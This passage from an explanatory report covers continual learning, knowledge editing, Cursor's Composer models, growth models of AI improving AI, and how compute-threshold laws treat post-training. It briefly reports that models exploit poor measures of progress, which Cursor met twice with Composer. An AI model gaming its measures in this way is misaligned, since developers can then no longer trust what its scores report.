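The weight updates may not be needed at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, kept the search procedure but replaced training with a written memory. Every few steps, the model recorded practical lessons from failed attempts and the ideas behind successful ones, and the relevant notes went into the prompts for later attempts. This method outperformed test-time training on all five mathematical tasks, with 83–85% less compute and 48–58% less running time.

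The margins were small. On the Erdős problem, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380862 with the memory and 0.380876 with training. Liu and colleagues also took the training results from the original papers instead of repeating the runs, so chance could account for some of the differences. In two of their nine comparisons, a frozen model with no memory did slightly better than the trained one. It is therefore doubtful that the weight updates contributed much on these tasks.

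### Updates in seconds

Several methods are faster still because they do most of the work in advance or change very little.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data. Given a passage, the model writes out facts that follow from it and is then trained on that text in a quick LoRA run. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing text that leads to better answers.

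After training directly on a passage, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. After two rounds of this reinforcement learning, training on material the model wrote itself raised the figure to 47.0%, slightly higher than training on material from the much larger GPT-4.1. Writing and testing one update took 30 to 45 seconds, which is quick for a single passage but slow when reinforcement learning has to try thousands of updates.

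A hypernetwork is a separate network that produces weights for the main one, which removes even the short training run. In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained one on 479 tasks. From a sentence or two describing a new task, it generates a complete LoRA adapter in a single forward pass. On tasks it had not seen, these adapters did better than one adapter trained on all the tasks together, but worse than adapters trained specifically for each task.

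*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), from the same group, uses a hypernetwork to generate an adapter from a document, so that the model can answer questions about it without rereading it. With the adapter, the model could retrieve a planted fact from documents more than four times as long as it could normally process. But finding a planted fact is much easier than learning a subject, and the method is fast because the hypernetwork was trained beforehand. A hypernetwork trained only on existing kinds of task has no obvious way to produce an adapter for an ability that no model has yet.

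Knowledge editing makes the smallest change, by rewriting one stored fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a well-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a weight matrix W in one of the model's MLP blocks as a table that turns a subject into information about it. If the vector k stands for the Eiffel Tower and v for the new information that it is in Rome, the edit has to make W′k equal v. ROME uses

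W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying both sides by k shows that the edited matrix maps k to v, because the fraction then reduces to v − Wk, which is added to Wk. The vector u is chosen using statistics on many other subjects so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. The added matrix has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter, but it comes from a formula rather than a training run.

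Editing one fact in a model's weights often leaves the facts that depend on it unchanged. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may still give directions to it from Notre-Dame. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing methods also change these dependent facts. The methods frequently failed to do so, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, too, text outside the model worked better than a change to its weights.

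Edits also interfere with each other. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied them one after another in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its general ability. Eventually, a single further edit could ruin the model.

### What do repeated updates damage?

The same problem affects training in general. A network stores many abilities in the same weights, so learning something new can overwrite something old. SEAL's scores on earlier passages fell as the model learned later ones.

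Reinforcement learning seems to make models forget less of what they could already do than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared the two methods in *RL's Razor* (2025), using language models and a simulated robot. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended mainly on how far its output probabilities on the new task had moved from the starting model's.

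Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than fine-tuning on a dataset does, because it works on the model's own attempts. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the model gives the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning mostly finds and strengthens the first, while a fine-tuning dataset may happen to contain only the second. On a standard measure of how far probabilities have moved, learning to always give the first answer shifts the model by ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, while learning to always give the second shifts it by ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

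Reinforcement learning has no protection against forgetting beyond its tendency to keep the model close to where it started. When Shenfeld and colleagues built a fine-tuning dataset that required the smallest possible shift, fine-tuning on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The finding also gives little assurance about a long series of updates, because each may stay close to the model before it, yet a thousand small shifts in different directions can still leave the model far from the original.

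Long runs of reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Entropy, H, is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is always certain of one. Without any countermeasure, their models' scores followed

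score = b − a × e^H

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. If a is 10 and b is 70, a model with an entropy of 1 scores about 43, and the score can't rise above 60, which it reaches when the entropy hits zero. At that point every attempt is the same, and there is nothing left for reinforcement learning to compare. Entropy fell mostly early in training, so the models used up much of their variety in return for quick gains. Methods that slow the fall raise the ceiling.

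Cursor did not see this trade-off in Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose throughout the run. Cursor takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning was adding correct solutions the model couldn't reach before, which conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found on smaller models. Cursor never repeated a task and moved to harder ones as training went on, which may have helped keep the attempts varied. However, the result comes from a single run that Cursor judged on its own tasks.

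A network trained for long enough can become worse at learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of object. A network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. Its earlier training had made gradient steps less effective. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline.

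These networks were small, so the numbers are a poor guide to how a model with a trillion weights would behave. But the experiment shows that a developer can't keep running the same training procedure on the same network forever and assume it will keep learning equally well.

### Why did Cursor move to a new base model?

If quick updates accumulated without limit, Cursor would have had little reason to replace the model underneath them. It has done so repeatedly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores on one version of CursorBench:

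| Model | Base model | CursorBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 1 | An earlier one | 38.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None of Cursor's training | 36.0% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 61.3% |

Scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base added 6 points. Composer 2 added another 17 points with a new base, Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining on code, and a large reinforcement learning run. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed, but Kimi K2.5 scored below Composer 1, so most of the gain came after Cursor began training it. In tests on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor found that more continued pretraining led to higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

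The gain was also concentrated on Cursor's own kind of task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, compared with the 73.0% that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. (Kimi scored 65.1% when Cursor ran the test with its own tools, so part of Composer's advantage is that it knows those tools well.)

Cassano describes two phases of reinforcement learning. A model improves very quickly at first, as it learns to do things correctly and not merely plausibly. After that, each improvement takes a lot of compute. Cassano says this is his own theory, but it fits the curves that Ord and Khatri's team describe.

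After Composer 2.5, Cursor and SpaceXAI trained a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. The Decoder reports ten to twenty times the compute and a size similar to that of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The model was probably Grok 4.5. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 and was the first model the two companies trained together.

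The switch doesn't prove that further updates to Composer had stopped working. Cassano had already said that Cursor began with other companies' base models because this was the fastest way to get a useful product to users, and that it hoped to make its own. SpaceX then bought Cursor's parent company, which gave Cursor access to far more chips. Cursor still offers Composer 2.5 and plans new models of that size.

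The base model changed again within months. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a new base model, larger than Grok 4.6's, and a longer reinforcement learning run on tasks that take many hours. The score on a newer version of CursorBench rose from 40.4% to 46.3%.

Much of what Cursor had learned from earlier models carried over through data and training tasks rather than weights. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers and AI agents work together. Large groups of agents running the previous model also built and tested the reinforcement learning tasks for the new one. A new base model starts without the old model's weight updates, but it can be trained on the old model's data and the tasks the old model built.

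This kind of accumulation is slower than a five-hour update because the benefit arrives only with the next large run, but it avoids the damage that repeated updates do to a single network. It also risks contaminating the training data. For example, an old copy of Cursor's code base accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench.

### Continual learning in use by late 2026

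Continual learning usually means that a model keeps learning from its work after release, as an employee does. Cursor's system for updating its Composer model is the best-documented commercial example, but it falls well short of that. An employee can learn from one correction, while Composer needs billions of tokens from many users to become slightly better on average, and everyone gets the same new version. A programmer who corrects Composer in the morning may well be using new weights by the afternoon, but that one correction will have hardly changed them.

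Cursor says it is exploring model versions for particular organisations or types of work. A server can already hold a separate adapter for each customer, so the harder part is getting enough signal from one organisation to train on.

Researchers at other companies also regard the problem as open. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them what technical obstacle would be the most likely reason if superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2036. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named a combination of poor generalisation and a failure to solve continual learning. He thought this outcome unlikely, partly because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab agreed with the scenario and added that users tend to be amazed by each new model,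 but that after about a month it "starts to feel dumb".

Cursor expects its cycle to become longer. Most users now react within an hour of receiving an edit, but as Composer takes on bigger jobs in the background, they may check its work only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. Cassano says Cursor is still shortening the cycle while it finds the right settings, but will later have to lengthen it so that the model can learn from longer tasks.

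## Does training time still limit how fast AI could improve AI?

Training time would probably slow an AI that was improving its own successors, but not enough to stop the improvement from accelerating. This result comes from a simple growth model by Tom Davidson of Forethought and depends on training runs getting shorter as software improves. Experiments, training tasks and tests may slow progress more than training runs do.

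### The argument and who holds it

The months-long-training premise is part of a longer argument about speed:

1. An AI made of neural weights can become more capable only if its weights change.
2. A change large enough to matter requires a new frontier training run.
3. Such a run takes months.
4. So AI can improve itself only in steps that are months apart.

The argument is a reply to the older idea of an AI that rewrites itself. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 explanation that recursion begins when someone gives an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

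I. J. Good's 1965 version, quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), fits neural networks better. In it, a machine designs a better machine, which someone or something still has to build. Building a neural network consists mostly of training it.

Different people hold different parts of the argument. Davidson set it out in March 2025 to answer it, and he accepts that a leading run takes about three months. Ege Erdil built a version of Davidson's model in which developers must train every new generation from scratch, which is the strictest reading of the claim that real progress needs a new run. Beren Millidge of Zyphra holds a milder version. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a report on a podcast debate from September 2026, Millidge says a base model eventually saturates if developers keep training it, so they end up training a new one. But Millidge doesn't accept the argument's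 conclusion, and he expects the cycle to get much shorter.

### Does each improvement need a new run?

A model can do more with the same weights if it has better tools, a better prompt or more time to reason. In the experiments with test-time training, a written memory worked at least as well as updating the weights. But the largest of these gains, from longer reasoning, came mostly after reinforcement learning had trained models to use the extra tokens well.

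The claim that a worthwhile change needs a new frontier run is weaker if "frontier run" means a pretraining run. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. Cursor's five-hour updates show that a company can release new weights far more often than it pretrains, though each update adds very little.

Small updates may not replace large runs for long. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the hosting company Baseten, says that a model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by fine-tuning or on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but O'Neill says it changes the weights too little to put much new knowledge into the model.

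Frontier pretraining still seems to take months, but improvements don't have to be months apart, because runs can overlap. If a developer starts a five-month run every month, a new model arrives every month.

Overlapping runs don't help as much with feedback from one model to the next. Suppose the model that finishes in June discovers a better network design. The runs due to finish from July to October have already started with the old design, so the first model with the new one arrives in November. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "generation time" for the delay between a model and the first successor built with its discoveries. Here it is five months, however many runs overlap. The developer can shorten it only for discoveries that can be used in a run already under way or in post-training, such as a better way to filter data or a better set of practice tasks.

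### Davidson's growth model

Davidson's model starts from the moment when AI can do all the work of AI research. "Software" in this model means everything except chips that determines how capable an AI is, and it has doubled when the same amount of compute achieves as much as twice the compute did before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* writes a model of this kind as

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

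where A is the quality of the software, C is the amount of compute, and δ is a constant. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. That multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. But the easiest ideas have now gone, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Davidson's best guess is that software has to double about five times before its pace of improvement doubles, which corresponds to λ − β = 0.2. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If it is five, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a month, the second takes 26 or 27 days, and the infinite series of doublings takes 7.7 months in total.

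Software can't improve infinitely, so the model must become inaccurate before it predicts infinite improvement. Its results are still useful for comparing how long an explosion would take with and without retraining.

Davidson then adds training as a separate step. Suppose researchers need nine months to find the improvements for a new generation of AI, and training it takes another three. After five doublings of software, the research takes four and a half months. Training still takes three, because developers use their efficiency gains to make a more capable model with the same compute.

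To double the speed of the whole cycle, the developer needs one more software doubling. It uses this one to train an equally good model with half the compute, in six weeks, rather than a better model. The full cycle then takes six months instead of twelve. With retraining, the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the first doubling still takes a month, the infinite series of doublings takes 9.2 months.

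Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. In Davidson's most aggressive case, the pace of progress doubles with each doubling of software, but with retraining it takes two software doublings to double the pace. The whole series of software doublings then takes 3.4 months instead of two, about 70% longer.

### Why does the spreadsheet give a longer delay?

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which automated research arrives suddenly. It starts when a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP has just produced an AI able to do all the research. Software then begins to double about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The version with retraining splits compute equally between finding better algorithms and training the AI further with the latest ones, while the version without it spends all the compute on finding algorithms, which take effect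 at once.

Further training changes the AI slowly at first, because it adds to the 100 days of training the AI already has. After 60 days, each new FLOP is worth four of the original ones, but the AI's total training has grown only to the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By day 200, the total reaches 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The table gives the number of months until software in the model becomes infinitely good:

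| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Starting from a 100-day run | Starting from a 30-day run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if training runs initially take 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially take 30. Davidson concludes that the explosion would last more than ten months with the 100-day starting point and more than seven with the 30-day one, unless the other assumptions are very extreme, like those in the bottom row.

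Every row is based on faster acceleration than Davidson's best guess of five doublings. With that guess, an explosion starting from 100-day runs would presumably take more than 27 months.

In the spreadsheet, research suddenly speeds up tenfold while training runs are still at their original length, so the delay is much longer than the 20% in the theoretical version. In the theoretical version, developers have been shortening their runs as software improved, so training is already quick when progress becomes very fast.

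The theoretical version fits a gradual speed-up better, but frontier runs were still getting longer up to about 2025. Faster progress should push developers towards shorter runs, as Epoch AI has argued. Until there is clear evidence that developers are shortening their runs, the 20% figure looks too favourable to a fast explosion, and an outcome between the two versions seems more likely.

### What does the result depend on?

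Davidson calls the analysis a rough research note, and changing several of its assumptions could change the answer a lot. For example, it assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs. Shortening a run is easy if better software lets a model learn from fewer tokens, and so in fewer steps. If better software instead lets a smaller model do the same job, the number of steps may stay the same, and each step must finish sooner to shorten the run. The limits on parallel training would then matter, and Davidson says retraining could slow an explosion much more.

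A minimum run length would also change the shape of the growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability can't grow without limit before a fixed date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If each generation always takes three months, there are only four in a year, so the total improvement that year is finite.

Those four improvements could still be enormous. If capability, on some scale, rose 10-fold in the first generation, 100-fold in the second, 1,000-fold in the third and 10,000-fold in the fourth, it would rise by a factor of ten billion in a year. Nobody has a good reason to expect those numbers, but they illustrate that training time limits how often AI can improve itself without limiting how much it gains each time.

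The spreadsheet also makes the generous assumption that an AI keeps the benefit of its old training while it learns with new algorithms. A new network design usually requires training from scratch, as in Erdil's version, and experiments on loss of plasticity suggest that developers can't keep training one network forever. The theoretical version, however, probably overstates the delay, because it assumes that research stops while a model trains. In practice, researchers keep working during a run.

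Both versions measure efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given set of chips can supply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an AI could also work on making its successor more intelligent. A model that leaves this out is closer to a lower limit on what could happen.

### What if most of the steps are post-training?

Davidson doesn't model post-training, but he says that better post-training, and software that makes models cheaper to run, could allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch. The column without retraining covers improvements that take effect at once, such as better prompts and tools, and he thinks it might also fit fine-tuning.

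It fits reinforcement learning less well. A large run that waits for long rollouts can take weeks, which is closer to the 30-day column. For an AI that needs three software doublings to double its pace, that would mean about ten months, compared with 16 months if every generation starts from a 100-day run and five months if improvements are instant. This is a loose reading of the spreadsheet, since a short run of reinforcement learning can't add everything a new base model would.

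A more realistic case would mix the two. In the example with nine months of research and three of training, suppose only one generation in four needs a new base model and the other three each need two weeks of reinforcement learning. Average training time falls from three months to 1.1, but the average cycle shortens only from 12 months to 10.1, because research still takes nine.

If research took one month per generation instead of nine, the same change would shorten the average cycle from four months to 2.1. A developer therefore gains more from replacing pretraining with post-training as AI speeds up research. Davidson's assumption that research takes much longer than training was reasonable in early 2025, when he put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. It looks less safe now that Anthropic has produced three successively better base models between August and November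 2026.

### Was the final run ever the main delay?

Most of the compute that AI companies use for research and development doesn't go to the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compared three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
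| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the compute behind each released model, including its post-training, and converted it into dollars. The rest of the disclosed spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

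The figures are uncertain. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's share, and leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%. The figures also measure spending, not computation. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers have to debug them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

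An automated researcher may be able to save the most compute outside final training runs. If those runs take 10% of research compute, halving the compute they use frees 5% of the total, while halving the compute used for everything else frees 45%.

Compute shares are much less informative about calendar time. If final runs take 10% of a year's research compute, and each run uses 40% of the company's research chips, final runs occupy a quarter of the year, which matches the three-month run in the premise. Whether such a run delays progress depends on how much useful research the company can do on the other 60% of the chips in the meantime.

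METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

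AI has apparently doubled one company's pace of progress before anyone has solved the problem of long training runs. A doubling is far from explosive, though, and the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this material could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how METR ruled out training time as an obstacle, or whether METR considered it at length.

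### Why do experiments need so much compute?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much the need to test ideas slows researchers down. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how well the developer's methods use that compute. If each used to supply half of the growth in capability, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

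Methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of new methods rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to perhaps ten times as much, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

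By the same rule, researchers who worked 100 times as fast would improve methods only ten times as fast if they had no extra chips for experiments. The square root is an assumption, and an AI that chose its experiments better could make faster progress than the rule predicts. But a shortage of chips for experiments would slow an explosion even if training the final model took no time.

### Training tasks, tests and failed runs

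Reinforcement learning also requires tasks for the model to practise on. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that builds them. To teach a model to handle a cross-border company buyout, for example, a supplier hires an expert to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI labs buy thousands of these environments. AI agents can now help with many parts of this work, including the initial interviews with experts, so the need for new tasks may limit progress less as models improve.

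Someone also has to decide what counts as better. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses Cindy Wu's argument that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. A model can improve quickly on any measure it has, but if the measure is poor, the model learns to exploit it, and the developer has to repair the damage later. Cursor had this problem twice with Composer.

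Patel (2026) replies in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research already has measures that are hard to fake, such as pretraining loss on unseen text and how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel adds that a lab mainly needs to know whether a new method works and doesn't have to understand why. AI is already very good at well-defined problems of that kind in mathematics.

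He also thinks AI researchers can improve training data without much help from other experts. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared pretraining datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text.

This answers Wu well for pretraining, where the loss takes little compute to measure and is a fairly reliable test. It is less convincing for the work that post-training is now meant to teach. No single number shows whether an AI managed a long research project well, and filtering web pages doesn't produce such tasks. A test that takes an AI a week to complete also adds a week to the cycle, however quickly training updates the weights.

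Patel changed his mind on this question within a few months. In August 2026, he said in his introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that he had long expected compute and data from human experts to slow progress significantly. By November, he expected superintelligence by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

Failed runs use up compute and time. If a developer has to repeat a quarter of its three-month runs from the start, a successful model takes four months on average. Long runs are especially at risk of this because a mistake in the plan may not show for weeks. An AI that could predict from small experiments which large runs would fail would therefore save calendar time, even if the runs stayed just as long.

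### Would a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that researchers disagree about whether a data bottleneck would slow an intelligence explosion that forecasters expect to take less than a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a bottleneck would slow it only slightly.

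The argument starts from the point that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less compute and data, so an intelligence explosion driven by software doesn't need ever more text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have improved it mostly by drawing on what people already know, for instance by paying bankers to build example financial models. Once AI is better than any expert, it has to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Reinforcement learning shows that this is possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but Forethought expects improvement to be slower this way.

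New ideas cause a further delay, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, from millions of articles, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, its own description will at first be the only material about the new design. Models need far more examples than people do to learn something well, so the AI might be worse at using its own invention than at using the transformer. It could write the missing examples, but that takes compute.

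Forethought thinks these problems slow every step by about the same proportion, so the steps still get shorter. For example, if each step took 50% longer, steps that would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months would take 15, 12 and 9.6. The author would be surprised if data made the explosion more than twice as long.

The weak point is the assumption that every step slows down equally. If good data became harder to create at every step, so that the first took 1.5 times as long, the second twice as long and the third 2.7 times as long, the steps would take 15, 16 and 17 months, and progress would slow down. There is no clear evidence yet about which pattern is right, because no AI has had to build most of its own training material above the level of human experts.

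The same article acknowledges that a shortage of data could significantly delay the point at which AI takes over AI research. There is little written record of skills such as choosing good research questions, so developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of the job.

It also identifies a compute problem that it considers more serious than any shortage of data. Some better methods show their full value only in larger training runs. If software would improve only half as fast without growth in training compute, the returns to research in Davidson's model would halve, which could push λ below β and prevent acceleration altogether. Training time matters here because a developer with a fixed number of chips can make a run larger only by taking chips away from experiments or by letting the run last longer.

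### Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill

Practitioners in the September 2026 debate disagreed about these limits. John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, and Millidge agrees. O'Neill expects it to take five to ten years. According to 张, all three still expect the gap between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour.

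Schulman thinks progress isn't explosive yet because research still depends on things that models do badly. In Patel's transcript, he says a model can write far more code than a person but doesn't make that person 100 times as productive, because its judgment is worse and it can't check its own work well enough. He still expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer work in three or four years, partly because AI research involves so much code and mathematics, which suit AI.

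Millidge is more concerned about whether an AI can keep the whole loop going by itself. It would have to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose the next goal without drifting off course.

O'Neill doubts that systems trained with today's methods can find the methods that will replace them. He points out that the steady progress of computer chips depended on a series of separate inventions, each arriving as the previous one reached its limits. Similarly, reinforcement learning took over in language models when the returns to pretraining began to fall. If the next advance needs an equally large change of direction, a system trained to improve known measures may never find it. OpenAI's early researchers nearly missed such a change. Schulman recalls a feeling at OpenAI that predicting the next word couldn't lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little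 to the loss.

O'Neill's estimate of five to ten years also reflects the time a researcher needs to absorb the results of one experiment and decide what to try next. Shorter training runs wouldn't remove this limit.

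## Do rules and limits built around large training runs catch post-training?

Laws in Europe and the United States identify the most powerful AI models by the compute used to train them, and they count post-training towards the total. But a small amount of post-training can greatly improve a model, and a company that further trains someone else's model may have no duties under these laws.

A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, so a compute threshold lets a government set duties before a risky model exists. This suited the years when pretraining was nearly all of training and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were still relying on that pattern while companies turned to reasoning models. Caputo also thought gains from pretraining might be stalling. They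 have since sped up again, but post-training has grown too, so the warning still applies.

### How do the laws count post-training?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, counting pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges that model equally capable.

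Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. When the original developer does the extra training, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the compute to its total.

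The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and calls a model above it a "frontier model". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

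SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model but doesn't set a numerical threshold like the EU's one-third. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to require a new report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from one of these with over $5 million of compute. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so the two laws should treat most post-training alike. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups both with a similar Illinois law as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

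### Adding 20% to a base model

Suppose a company gives a base model reinforcement learning worth 20% of its original training compute. Which rules start to apply depends on the size of the base model and on who does the extra training:

| Base model (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | The original developer adds the 20% | Another company adds the 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | The EU presumption starts to apply | No new duties |
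| 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | California's and New York's rules start to apply; the EU presumption already did | Probably no new duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | All three already apply | Probably no new duties |

In the EU, the second company stays below one third in every row, so it doesn't become a provider. The original developer still has its own duties, but they apply to the model it released.

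California's law is harder to apply to the second company. In the middle row, the modified model seems to count as a frontier model, because its total includes the original run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The second company has used only 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the first stopped at 9 × 10²⁵. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model. A court could count the original run toward the second company's total, since the counting rule mentions that run, but the wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

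The definition of a frontier developer includes compute that a developer "intends to use", so the original developer can't avoid qualifying by leaving reinforcement learning until later. If it plans the extra 20% from the beginning, it is a frontier developer as soon as it starts training.

Cursor built Composer 2 by heavily modifying another company's model. Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as training the base model, far above the EU's one-third threshold. If the earlier estimate of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Cursor's training is about right, that training alone also exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total for the whole model, about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well below California's threshold.

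Counting FLOP also understates how much GPU time reinforcement learning takes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run did about a twentieth as much arithmetic per GPU-hour as the pretraining of its base model. At that efficiency, a company modifying another developer's model would need almost seven times as many GPU-hours as pretraining took to reach the EU's threshold of a third of the FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 18 million GPU-hours, or $35 million at $2 each, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining. More efficient systems narrow the gap, but a company could still spend more on modifying a model than its developer spent on pretraining it and remain below the threshold.

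### Are compute thresholds still useful?

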